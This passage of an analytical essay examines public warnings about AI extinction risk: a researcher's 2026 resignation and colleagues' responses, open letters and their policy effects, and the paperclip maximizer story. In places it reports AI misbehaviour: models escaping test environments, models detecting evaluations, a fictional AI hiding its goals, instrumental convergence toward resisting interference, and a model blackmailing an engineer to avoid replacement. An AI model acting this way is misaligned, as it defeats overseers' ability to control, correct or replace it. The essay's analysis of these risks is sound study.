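He then wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it might wipe out humanity before the decade ends, and that senior people tone this down for the press but admit in private that they are afraid. He added, "No other human activity poses this level of danger" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026).

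According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), the researcher thought safety work was too weak for the pressure the companies were under, and that private companies shouldn't be deciding alone whether to build such systems. He didn't accuse anyone of faking that work, and he didn't think existing models were about to kill anyone. He told CNN the next evening that what scared him was AI that could make itself more intelligent.

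Less than an hour and a half after Coxon made his claim about his colleagues, one of them, Evan Hubinger, confirmed it. Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", put the chance of that happening within a decade above 10 percent, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. When Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected the posts two days later, Hubinger's reply had 40.2 million views and the post he was replying to had 24.1 million. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the opening post of Coxon's thread had passed 150 million views by then.

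Other researchers followed. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Joe Benton, also at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said many researchers there thought the same.

Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who later worked on AI safety for the US government, had long expected AI to progress gradually. But he now saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. He also joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

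These people agreed with Coxon more about the danger than about the companies. Hubinger said that Anthropic was "trying its best", which is hard to reconcile with Coxon's charge that it was acting irresponsibly. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called the pace of development "frankly terrifying" but said he didn't know how likely literal extinction was. Christiano was joining the board of one of the two companies that Coxon had just condemned.

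The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, rejected the warning outright. He attributed it to fear of change and of data centres, "all the fears that have coalesced in one well-written tweet". The Next Web's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026) notes that the Pentagon was in court with Anthropic over the company's refusal to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Michael told reporters that the department had already moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other suppliers. Anyone who discounts Hubinger's opinion because he works for Anthropic should also discount Michael's because of this dispute. Michael's remark also didn't address any step in the argument for the danger.

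### Why a junior employee?

Howard Becker argued in 1967 that organisations have a "hierarchy of credibility", in which people assume that those at the top know best how things really are. Hinton's warning fits this well, but Coxon's doesn't seem to. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called him "low-level", and a former colleague described him as a "normal researcher", according to ChinaTechNews' *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026). Being ordinary may have helped him, because he was reporting what the people around him thought, and a typical employee is a good witness to that. But the hierarchy still mattered, because Hubinger and other senior people vouched for him almost at once.

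The timing also helped Coxon. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reports that these disclosures had already raised fears of models going rogue. Hinton had no comparable incidents to cite in 2023. Lichtenberg adds that many Americans had turned against data centres since February, so Coxon's audience was already angry with the industry.

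Lichtenberg also suggests a less flattering explanation, the "availability cascade". The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use this term for a process in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, and so more of them repeat it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the 150 million views are no reason to think Coxon more likely to be right than Sharma, whose similar statement got a million views.

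### Testimony against interest

People tend to believe a speaker who has something to lose by speaking. American courts normally exclude second-hand statements, but they make an exception for some statements so damaging to the speaker's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made them only if they were true. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, a convicted criminal had little influence when he argued for weaker prosecutors but was persuasive when he argued for stronger ones.

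Giving something up to make a claim can be taken as a sign of sincerity, because a liar would usually choose a more profitable lie. It doesn't show that the claim is true, since someone can give up a fortune for a belief that turns out to be wrong. To apply this test, we need to know what each person gave up, kept and stood to gain.

Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said (*Scoop*, 2026). He didn't say how much the shares would have been worth, but Anthropic was preparing to sell stock to the public at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion. He also said he was leaving the industry, presumably giving up a very high salary. However, he kept his shares in OpenAI, which was planning its own stock sale. A warning that hurt only Anthropic might have made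 those shares more valuable, but he accused both companies.

He gained fame, and nine days after he resigned, Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* (2026) called him the face of AI safety. He probably wasn't counting on fame, since Sharma's resignation seven months earlier had received little attention.

Kokotajlo's case is stronger in one respect, because he risked shares that he already owned. He now runs a small research organisation that studies the future of AI, so he has a professional interest in people taking the subject seriously, but he acquired that interest after he had risked the shares. Leike gave up a senior post and joined Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, within two weeks. His criticism may still be sincere, since a person worried about safety might well choose the company with the better reputation for it, but he gave up much less than he would have by leaving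 the industry.

Hinton was 75 when he left Google and said that his age was one of his reasons. He probably lost little money that he needed. He risked the reputation of his life's work, and he told the New York Times that a part of him now regretted that work. Hawking and Gates gave up nothing. Musk helped to found OpenAI in 2015 and started another AI company in 2023, so his stake in the industry has grown while he has been issuing warnings.

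The people who spoke up and stayed in their jobs are harder to assess. Hubinger's post appeared weeks before the expected stock sale. Axios reports that many people saw it either as a terrible blunder or as deliberate marketing, and whether it counts as testimony against interest depends on which is closer to the truth. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1 percent better chance of survival, though nobody had offered him that trade. There is also some evidence that Anthropic looks for people who talk this way. In another Axios *Scoop* (2026), from August, a job applicant recalled telling an interviewer that they would not be happy if the company's stock went to zero, and thought the answer was badly received. The story comes from an anonymous website and deserves caution, but if it is typical, indifference to money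 is partly a condition of getting hired, and an employee who professes it gives weaker evidence of sincerity.

Safety researchers also have an interest unrelated to shares, because their work matters more if AI is dangerous. This applies to Hubinger, Marks, Leike and Sharma, but not to Hinton or to Coxon, whose job was to make the models more capable. I think this makes Hinton's and Coxon's warnings somewhat better evidence of sincerity.

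### Does building AI help anyone predict its effects?

Even if all of them are sincere, critics can object that knowing how to train a neural network doesn't teach anyone how societies will respond to it. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), a study of 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades, found that simple extrapolation from past trends usually beat their forecasts. Hinton's own record is mixed. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years. Ten years later hospitals were still training them. By his own account, he has also made the opposite mistake, overestimating how long general AI might take to arrive.

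The objection is stronger against some parts of the claim than others. Hubinger is as well placed as anyone to say that developers can't yet reliably control which goals a model learns, because that is a technical question. But a historian or a political scientist might be better able to judge whether companies will slow down, or governments will step in before it is too late, because those questions are about institutions.

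One reply is that insiders see things the public can't. Axios points out that the big companies work with new models weeks before releasing them, and see early training results for later models months before release. In the week Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters it had started training a model much more powerful than any it had released. Coxon said it had become "just a daily fact" of the job that models recognised when someone was testing them.

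A head start of a few months is useful when the technology moves this fast. But Coxon feared systems that nobody had built, and he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety. Tobacco industry whistleblowers, by contrast, revealed what their companies knew and were hiding. Coxon's most important disclosure was that his colleagues were frightened. His account is strong evidence of their fear, which several of them confirmed, but weaker evidence that the fear was justified.

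Kokotajlo is a better answer to the objection, because forecasting the future of AI was part of his job at OpenAI. In 2021 he published a scenario that correctly anticipated $100 million training runs and American restrictions on exporting AI chips. However, he wrote it before he joined the company, so it is evidence of his skill as a forecaster but little evidence of the value of inside access. Predicting chip policy a year or two ahead is also much easier than predicting whether humanity will survive.

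Agreement among insiders is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because many started from the same ideas. Coxon read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school, long before he had inside knowledge of an AI company. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they were worried about safety, and they hired people who shared that worry. Marks found senior staff more concerned than junior staff, which may be because the most worried people joined first, though senior staff may also know more.

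### Are they moral entrepreneurs?

Becker's crusading reformers usually condemn what other people do. Prohibitionists campaigned against other people's drinking, and Anthony Comstock against obscene books that other people published. Hinton, Bengio and Coxon, however, had all helped to build what they were warning about. They have more in common with the physicists who worked on the atomic bomb and then campaigned for international control of it, although by then the bomb had destroyed two cities and nobody could call the danger speculative.

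Resigning put Coxon in the position of criticising what other people did, and he urged researchers still at the companies not to put their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'". Hubinger and Marks stayed, and look more like Becker's rule enforcers, whose jobs depend on there being a problem. Marks wrote that he hoped his research would make extinction less likely. But Becker's enforcers also tend to boast of their success, whereas Hubinger said publicly that his employer wasn't clearly on track to solve the problem he works on.

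In another way Coxon is a typical crusader. Becker observed that crusaders care more about ends than means and often leave others to write the rules. Forlini (2026) complained two days after the post that Coxon had frightened everyone without telling them what to do. Politicians were willing to propose measures. By October the New York City Council was considering a package of AI bills, and The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that its speaker, Julie Menin, had asked him to testify.

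## What did the open letters and joint statements do?

Coxon posted his warning alone, but many earlier warnings about AI were letters signed by hundreds or thousands of people. The best known date from 2015, 2023, 2024 and 2025, and in November 2026 governments and companies signed a joint declaration, the Paris Call. Most of these got plenty of press coverage, but it is much harder to tell whether any of them changed what governments or companies did.

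### How an open letter works

An open letter usually consists of a short text, a list of names, a demand and a press release. A short text is easier for many people to agree to and for reporters to quote. The names give readers who can't judge the argument a reason to take it seriously, and the demand gives politicians something to accept or refuse. The press release gives reporters the date they need, since a forecast of AI catastrophe doesn't have one.

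Organisers' press releases sometimes go further than the text people signed. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published a statement against superintelligence. The accompanying release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The institute's poll had found that 5 percent supported current, unregulated development. The other 95 percent presumably include people who were unsure or wanted only mild rules. A more direct finding from the same poll was that 64 percent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable.

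### From research to a pause

The Future of Life Institute published its first letter on AI, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), in January of that year, after a conference in Puerto Rico. The signatories asked only for more research. They wrote of avoiding "potential pitfalls" and didn't mention extinction. More than 70 researchers had signed by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), an announcement by CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. The total eventually passed 11,000. Yudkowsky, Hawking, Hinton, Bengio and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind all signed, and so did Yann LeCun and Oren Etzioni, who later argued against fears of superintelligence. They had little reason to refuse, since the letter called for more work in their own field and blamed nobody.

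Four days later Elon Musk, another signatory, announced he would donate $10 million for research grants to carry out the letter's request, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons. No other group of signatories got what they wanted so quickly. But Musk had also attended the conference, so he may have decided to give the money before the letter came out.

The Future of Life Institute asked for much more in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published on 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories called on all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", and they wanted governments to impose one if companies didn't agree to it quickly. Musk, Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, but *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose,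 2023) notes that few people at the leading AI companies did.

CBS News reported that none of the major companies paused and that Musk was quietly founding his own AI company at the time. Nine days after publishing the letter, the Future of Life Institute said in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it wasn't asking anyone to stop AI research in general. It added that these answers did "not necessarily reflect the views of the signatories".

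### Why people signed a letter they disagreed with

For *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at MIT, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred whose addresses were public, along with nearly every early signatory connected to MIT. They sent 143 emails and got 37 responses, including 21 interviews.

Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority didn't expect the apocalyptic outcome that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who directs research at an AI institute, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter.

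The signatories signed because they thought AI development was moving too fast and wanted to get someone's attention. Some hoped to give companies an excuse to be careful. Others wanted to reach the public or regulators. One of them, the roboticist Alan Winfield, said, "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." Many worried mostly about misinformation, fraud or lost jobs. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, and that he signed because "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

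Struckman and Kupiec got responses from only about a quarter of the people they emailed, and they admit to a very small sample and "unabashed sampling bias". They also did the interviews after critics had attacked the letter, which may have tempted some signatories to distance themselves from it. Their study therefore can't be used to estimate what share of all signatories disagreed with the text. But they found several who did, which is enough to show that a signature isn't a reliable sign of agreement. The number of signatures is also uncertain. Struckman and Kupiec put it at over 50,000 within two months, whereas the institute's page lists 31,810.

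### Twenty-two words

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk*. In a single sentence of 22 words, the signatories said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority", like reducing "other societal-scale risks" such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people who worked in AI signed the statement, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told Roose that he hadn't wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because that would have diluted the message.

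Joel Best divides claims into grounds, warrants and conclusions. Hendrycks left out almost all of the grounds. He did not explain how AI might cause extinction, how likely this is or when it might happen. The phrase "the risk of extinction from AI" presupposes that the risk exists.

Because the one-sentence statement gave no grounds, its signatories could each have a different danger in mind. Phillip Isola, an MIT computer scientist who signed both it and the pause letter, told Struckman that he was "most worried about the weaponization of this technology" by countries. Someone with that fear could sign alongside someone who expected a machine to escape human control.

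The statement's warrant is its comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Nearly everyone already thinks governments should guard against these, so anyone who agrees that AI belongs with them needs no further persuasion. The word "other" in "other societal-scale risks" places AI in that group without an argument. However, unlike AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons had already killed people on a huge scale.

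The comparison is also about priority, not probability. A signatory could think that AI was much less likely than nuclear war to kill everyone, but that the risk was still serious enough to deserve the same attention. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) blurred this distinction by putting the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". The release also described the coalition as "establishing" the risk as one of the world's most important problems. A list of names can establish a social problem in Spector and Kitsuse's sense, but it can't show that the danger is real.

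The conclusion, "a global priority", doesn't specify who should do what. The law professor Ryan Calo, writing in the magazine Undark, predicted that acting on it would mean "vague whitepapers", workshops and donations to computer science labs. Calo also took the word "priority" as an admission that money and attention are limited, so that devoting more to preventing extinction leaves less for addressing the harms AI already causes. And something called a priority can still get few resources. Governments say that pandemics are a priority, but the United Nations unit that supports the treaty against biological weapons has only a handful of staff.

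The organisers also had a purpose that didn't require a plan. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the preface was more than twice as long as the one-sentence statement. In it, the organisers said they wanted to "create common knowledge" of how many experts took the risk seriously. People who privately feared extinction may have kept quiet because they thought they were almost alone. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders, and a list of detailed proposals would have given them reasons not to sign.

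### Thirteen employees and 134,015 signatures

By contrast, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a letter that current and former AI company staff published on 4 June 2024, had few signatories and made exact demands (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar et al., 2024). It asked companies to promise not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body. It also asked them to promise to support open criticism and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed.

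TIME reported that eleven of the thirteen signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Their anonymity supported the complaint that employees were afraid to speak, though missing names would normally weaken a letter.

OpenAI dropped its threat to take departing critics' shares before the letter came out, so the letter didn't cause that change. Some of the letter's other demands later appeared in law. The California act that Newsom signed in September 2025 protects employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to give them an anonymous reporting channel. These provisions closely resemble the letter's demands, but legislators could have copied similar rules from many other industries.

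The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* went furthest, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. More than 15,000 people had signed by the end of the first day, and the institute has since counted 134,015. They include former Trump aide Steve Bannon, Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, Prince Harry, evangelical leaders, Hinton and Bengio. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had all signed the one-sentence 2023 statement, were not among the initial signatories.

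Supporters of the proposed prohibition on superintelligence disagreed about what it meant. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) called it a ban. In the press release, Tegmark said that experts "want to ban it", but Russell called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The definition of superintelligence also varied. The statement's preface defined it as AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but the press release defined it as AI that does so on "most" of them. A company might be free to build a system under the first definition but not under the second.

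On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The bill is stricter than the statement, whose signatories would lift the prohibition once their two conditions were met. It came eleven months after the statement but only two weeks after Coxon resigned, so the resignation may explain its timing better than the statement does.

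### When the signatories have to act

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, gives a count of 1,324, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories left open whether to slow development, but asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fortune (2026) reported that these would include ways to check that a slowdown was happening and that every company was following the same rules.

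Opponents of restrictions write open letters too. Four days earlier, Microsoft had organised one defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Willison counts 235 companies behind it, including Nvidia and OpenAI, which joined later.

The signatories of the Paris Call on 9 November 2026 mostly made promises about their own conduct. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries, ten companies and four civil-society groups. By the next day, Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, with Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain added, but only nine companies, because the Japanese firm Sakana AI had been dropped. In the Canadian version, the signatories want urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version adds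 "verification".

The drafters named loss of control, but not extinction, as a risk. The developers made one fairly concrete promise, to have ways of shutting down their models, even during training. They promised much less on outside testing. They would support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could change nothing and still claim to comply.

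*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA criticized the declaration as too weak, and notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. The US Treasury secretary joined the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. It is too early to know what the declaration will lead to. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported.

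### Breadth against precision

Organisers seem to face a trade-off between getting a wide range of people to sign and asking for something specific. The pause letter of 2023 specified an action, a threshold and a length of time, and few people at the leading companies signed it. The Center for AI Safety's statement, published only ten weeks later, specified none of these, and the chief executives of those companies signed it.

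The two texts differed in tone as well as precision. The pause letter accused AI companies of being in an "out-of-control race", which probably discouraged their staff from signing, whereas the one-sentence statement criticised nobody. Hinton signed only the statement, but he still worked at Google when the letter came out.

A strong demand does not always mean fewer signatures, either. The 2025 statement has a much stronger demand than the 2023 sentence and far more signatures. Members of the public could support a prohibition without giving anything up, since only a few companies would have to obey it. Precise demands seem to deter the people who would have to comply. When company leaders did sign, the demand was vague, as in 2023, or addressed to the government, as in *Pacing the Frontier*, or hedged, as in Paris. The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of a letter's strength.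 A more informative measure is how many signatories would have to give something up if their demand were met.

### Effects on attention and on policy

The pause letter "made headlines around the world", Aguirre (2024) wrote for the institute a year later in *The Pause Letter*. But GPT-4 was also making headlines that month. To separate their effects on coverage, a researcher would need daily counts of news coverage to check whether it jumped when the letter came out, and how many of the new articles mentioned the letter.

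The researcher would also have to include letters that few people remember, to avoid the habit Miller criticised of picking only successes. In February 2024 the same institute and the Elders, a group of former world leaders, published an open letter urging governments to deal with AI, climate change, pandemics and nuclear weapons. It has 2,672 signatures.

Effects on policy are harder to show, because ChatGPT alarmed the signatories and the politicians at the same time. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei met President Biden that May before the Center for AI Safety published the 22-word statement they signed, so the statement can't have led to that meeting. Good evidence would be a draft law that changed after a letter appeared, minutes of a meeting where officials discussed it, or a politician using its words. In September 2023, for example, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission,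 quoted the 22-word statement in her annual address, but by then the EU had been working on its AI Act for more than two years.

The Paris Call lists earlier efforts that prepared the way for it, including a G7 process and a meeting of the UN Security Council. It mentions none of the five letters from 2015 to 2025. The omission is only weak evidence that the letters had no influence, since diplomats tend to cite other diplomats.

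It is just as hard to show an effect on companies. In April 2023 Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. He criticised the pause letter on the same occasion, and OpenAI may not have been ready to start training, so the letter may not have been the reason. Peter Reiner, one of the signatories Struckman interviewed, thought that companies had slowed down, but conceded that it was "impossible to know whether they would've rushed even faster". To find out, someone would have to compare the companies' training plans from before and after 22 March.

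## How did the paperclip maximizer come to stand for the danger?

The one-sentence statement of 2023 warned of extinction without explaining how AI might cause it. For years, people who wanted to explain this had told a story about paperclips. Someone builds an extremely capable machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it destroys humanity because it needs the materials. The paperclips were only an example, but the story became the best-known illustration of AI catastrophe and influenced what people thought the danger was.

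### Why campaigns start with a case

Joel Best uses the term "typifying example" for a case that comes to stand for a whole problem. In *Monster Hype*, published in Education Next, he describes how Americans usually create a new social problem by picking an awful example, naming the problem and adding statistics. For "school shootings", the example was the 1999 massacre at Columbine High School in Colorado.

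A case like this gets attention and also suggests what causes the problem, who its victims are and what would fix it. The textbook chapter *Making Social Problems* adds that claims usually have a villain, and that audiences sympathise most with victims they think well of, such as hard-working students. Best (1989) argued that these images shape how policymakers respond. Very few murders of young Americans happen at school, but after Columbine, youth violence looked like a problem of angry boys taking guns into suburban schools, and the obvious remedies were guards, locked doors and drills. Muschert (2019), in *Afterword*, calls Columbine an "inaccurate exemplar" of youth violence and says that extreme cases have too much influence on public debate.

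Columbine was a real event, but in the early 2000s people who feared AI catastrophe had no such event to point to, so they invented an example, the paperclip maximizer. They could design it to make the point they wanted, and nobody could debunk it by checking whether it had happened. However, it had no victim with a name and a photograph, whereas the missing-children campaign had Adam Walsh.

### From a mailing list to a browser game

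The idea that a machine might ruin the world for the sake of a harmless goal is older than the paperclip maximizer. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, suggested that a machine designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, might take over all of Earth's resources to build computers for the job.

The earliest known mention of paperclips is from 11 March 2003, when Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote to the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology, about an intelligence "devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He mentioned it only in passing. That summer Bostrom (2003) used the same example in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which he presented at a conference in Germany. He credited nobody, and he may have written the paper before Yudkowsky's post, so it isn't clear who thought of the example first.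 The *Paperclip maximizer* page on LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded, used to credit Bostrom. Its editors later credited conversations between the two men, and then Yudkowsky alone.

Bostrom called his paper a "cartoonish sketch" and mentioned paperclips only twice. He first used them to illustrate that an AI needn't have humanlike motives. Later he imagined well-meaning programmers mistakenly giving a machine the wrong goals, so that it turns the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. He still thought people should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could protect them from other dangers, such as the use of advanced nanotechnology in war.

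The paperclip maximizer reached a wider public through Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The book opens with a fable about sparrows who want to raise an owl, but people mostly remembered the paperclips, and the profile *The Misfit Prodigy* calls them his most famous idea. The story changed as people retold it. In CSER's September 2014 article *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, someone programs the machine to get paperclips and it starts by collecting them. In Innovation Toronto's *Techies do not believe that artificial intelligence will run out of control*, the machine "decides" to amass them, which makes it sound wilful. In *The Misfit Prodigy*, someone asks it to improve the output of a paperclip factory, so the trouble begins with a careless order.

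On 9 October 2017 the game designer Frank Lantz released *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game in which the player is the paperclip-making AI. According to 50 Years of Text Games' *2017*, two million people played it. Players begin by making one paperclip per click, then buy equipment, play the stock market, and win humanity's trust by curing baldness and bringing about world peace. Eventually they take the Earth apart for wire and send out self-copying probes to do the same to the rest of the universe. The game's universe has enough matter for about 30 septendecillion paperclips, a 3 followed by 55 zeros.

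Business Insider's *A seemingly benign viral game about paperclips* used the game to explain why AI might be dangerous. Lantz also wanted players to notice how completely they had adopted a goal they knew was pointless. Staying up half the night to make imaginary paperclips gives a player some idea of how an intelligent being could pursue such a goal.

### The argument behind the story

The story depends on what Bostrom later named the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a machine's intelligence doesn't determine its goals. A machine could therefore be better than any human at science and strategy and still have making paperclips as its only goal.

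Suppose such a machine ranks its plans only by how many paperclips it expects from each. Plan A yields a billion paperclips and leaves humanity alone, while plan B yields a billion and one and kills everyone. The machine chooses plan B because human lives don't count in its ranking, not because it is hostile to people.

The paperclip maximizer also has to be capable enough to carry out such a plan. In LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, the machine improves its own intelligence because a smarter machine would make more paperclips. According to the page, a less intelligent machine might still take over a society that had already automated nearly everything.

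The last step is what philosophers call instrumental convergence, the claim that a capable machine would gather resources and resist interference whether its goal was to make paperclips or cure cancer. Bostrom's version adds that an agent that wants X won't rationally turn itself into one that wants Y, because then it would be less likely to achieve X. Instrumental convergence is the most important part of the argument, because without it the story is only about one badly chosen goal.

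Bostrom's story has no villain. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that it makes no more sense to call a paperclip maximizer a psychopath than to call a nuclear weapon one. If the programmers meant well, the danger looks like a technical mistake that calls for better engineering. Someone who learned about the danger this way would probably want to fund research, as the signatories of the 2015 open letter did, and would have less reason to ask who owned the machine or whether competition had made the owners careless. Bostrom also warned in the same paper that developers might build a superintelligence to serve only themselves, but that warning never became as famous as the paperclip example.

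The story also doesn't explain how likely the outcome is or how a machine would come to have such a goal. Many readers assumed that someone would tell it to make paperclips. Yudkowsky has since said he meant a machine whose makers give it a sensible goal, but which ends up with one that looks completely arbitrary to them, such as making tiny molecular shapes that resemble paperclips. LessWrong's editors renamed the machine a "squiggle maximizer" for this reason. The two readings need different remedies, because more careful instructions would help little if training could produce goals that nobody had asked for.

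### Silly, single-minded or already here?

Many people find the story too silly to take seriously. Innovation Toronto's article says it "does not sound terribly frightening" but credits Bostrom with a serious point. The silliness is partly deliberate. According to LessWrong, paperclips were a good choice because they have little emotional load, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. If the machine in the story were fighting a war, people might blame the war. Paperclips therefore suit a philosophy seminar, but they are a poor example for voters, who may reasonably wonder why anyone would build such a machine.

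A more serious objection is that real AI systems don't have a single fixed goal. A chatbot asked to help with a paperclip business writes a marketing plan, and it has clearly learned that its user wants to stay alive. Bostrom's argument that a machine would protect its goal was explicitly about machines with "a clearly identified top goal", and he doubted that humans have one.

Defenders reply that a system can understand what people want without caring about it, and that having ten goals instead of one doesn't help if human survival isn't among them. The argument indeed doesn't require paperclips or a single goal, but it does require a system that pursues some aim far enough to make seizing resources worthwhile. A thought experiment can't show whether training produces such systems, because that is a question about how particular machines behave.

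Other critics think the story describes corporations better than machines. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in 2017 that Silicon Valley's entrepreneurs feared a machine that would pursue growth at any cost because their own companies behaved that way. Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk* calls the thought experiment "a horror story about accumulation" and criticizes Bostrom for ignoring the economic system behind the race to build AI.

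In 2003, Bostrom had already partly answered Chiang's comparison of the paperclip maximizer to corporations. He wrote that corporations aren't superintelligences, because they are too loosely organised to count as a single intellect and do many things worse than one person can. Corporations also need workers, customers and courts, all of which can restrain them. The comparison doesn't make the machine any safer, because if people already struggle to control profit-seeking companies, they might find it even harder to control something more capable. But Chiang's version changes the remedy, since it gives people a reason to regulate companies now.

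### A story with dates

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the next few years. A fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own AI research, while China steals one of its models and tries to catch up. By late 2027 the company's newest system is hiding goals of its own. Researchers find evidence of these goals, and a committee has to decide whether to keep using the system. The story has two endings. In one, the company carries on for fear of losing to China, and a few years later the machines kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company returns to a safer system and humanity survives, although a small group of people holds enormous power.

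This story has much of what Bostrom's lacked, including a motive for building the machine and a moment when people could have chosen differently. The disaster results from a race between companies and countries as well as a technical failure, so slowing down becomes an obvious remedy. Politicians could also recognise the world they work in. Vice-President J. D. Vance said in May 2025 that he had read it.

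But detail can make a story more convincing while making it less likely to come true. In a 1983 study by psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people gave a higher probability to a deadly flood caused by a Californian earthquake than to a deadly flood anywhere in North America for any reason. The second must be at least as likely, because it includes the first. *AI 2027* has dozens of such details, and its writers didn't expect all of them to come true. They said that its dates were close to their single most likely timeline, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

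### The blackmail experiment

A month after *AI 2027*, Anthropic published an example that involved a real AI model. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had placed it in a fictional company and let it read the emails. The model could learn from them that another AI system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Fortune (2025) reported that the testers also prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions. In most runs, it threatened to reveal the affair.

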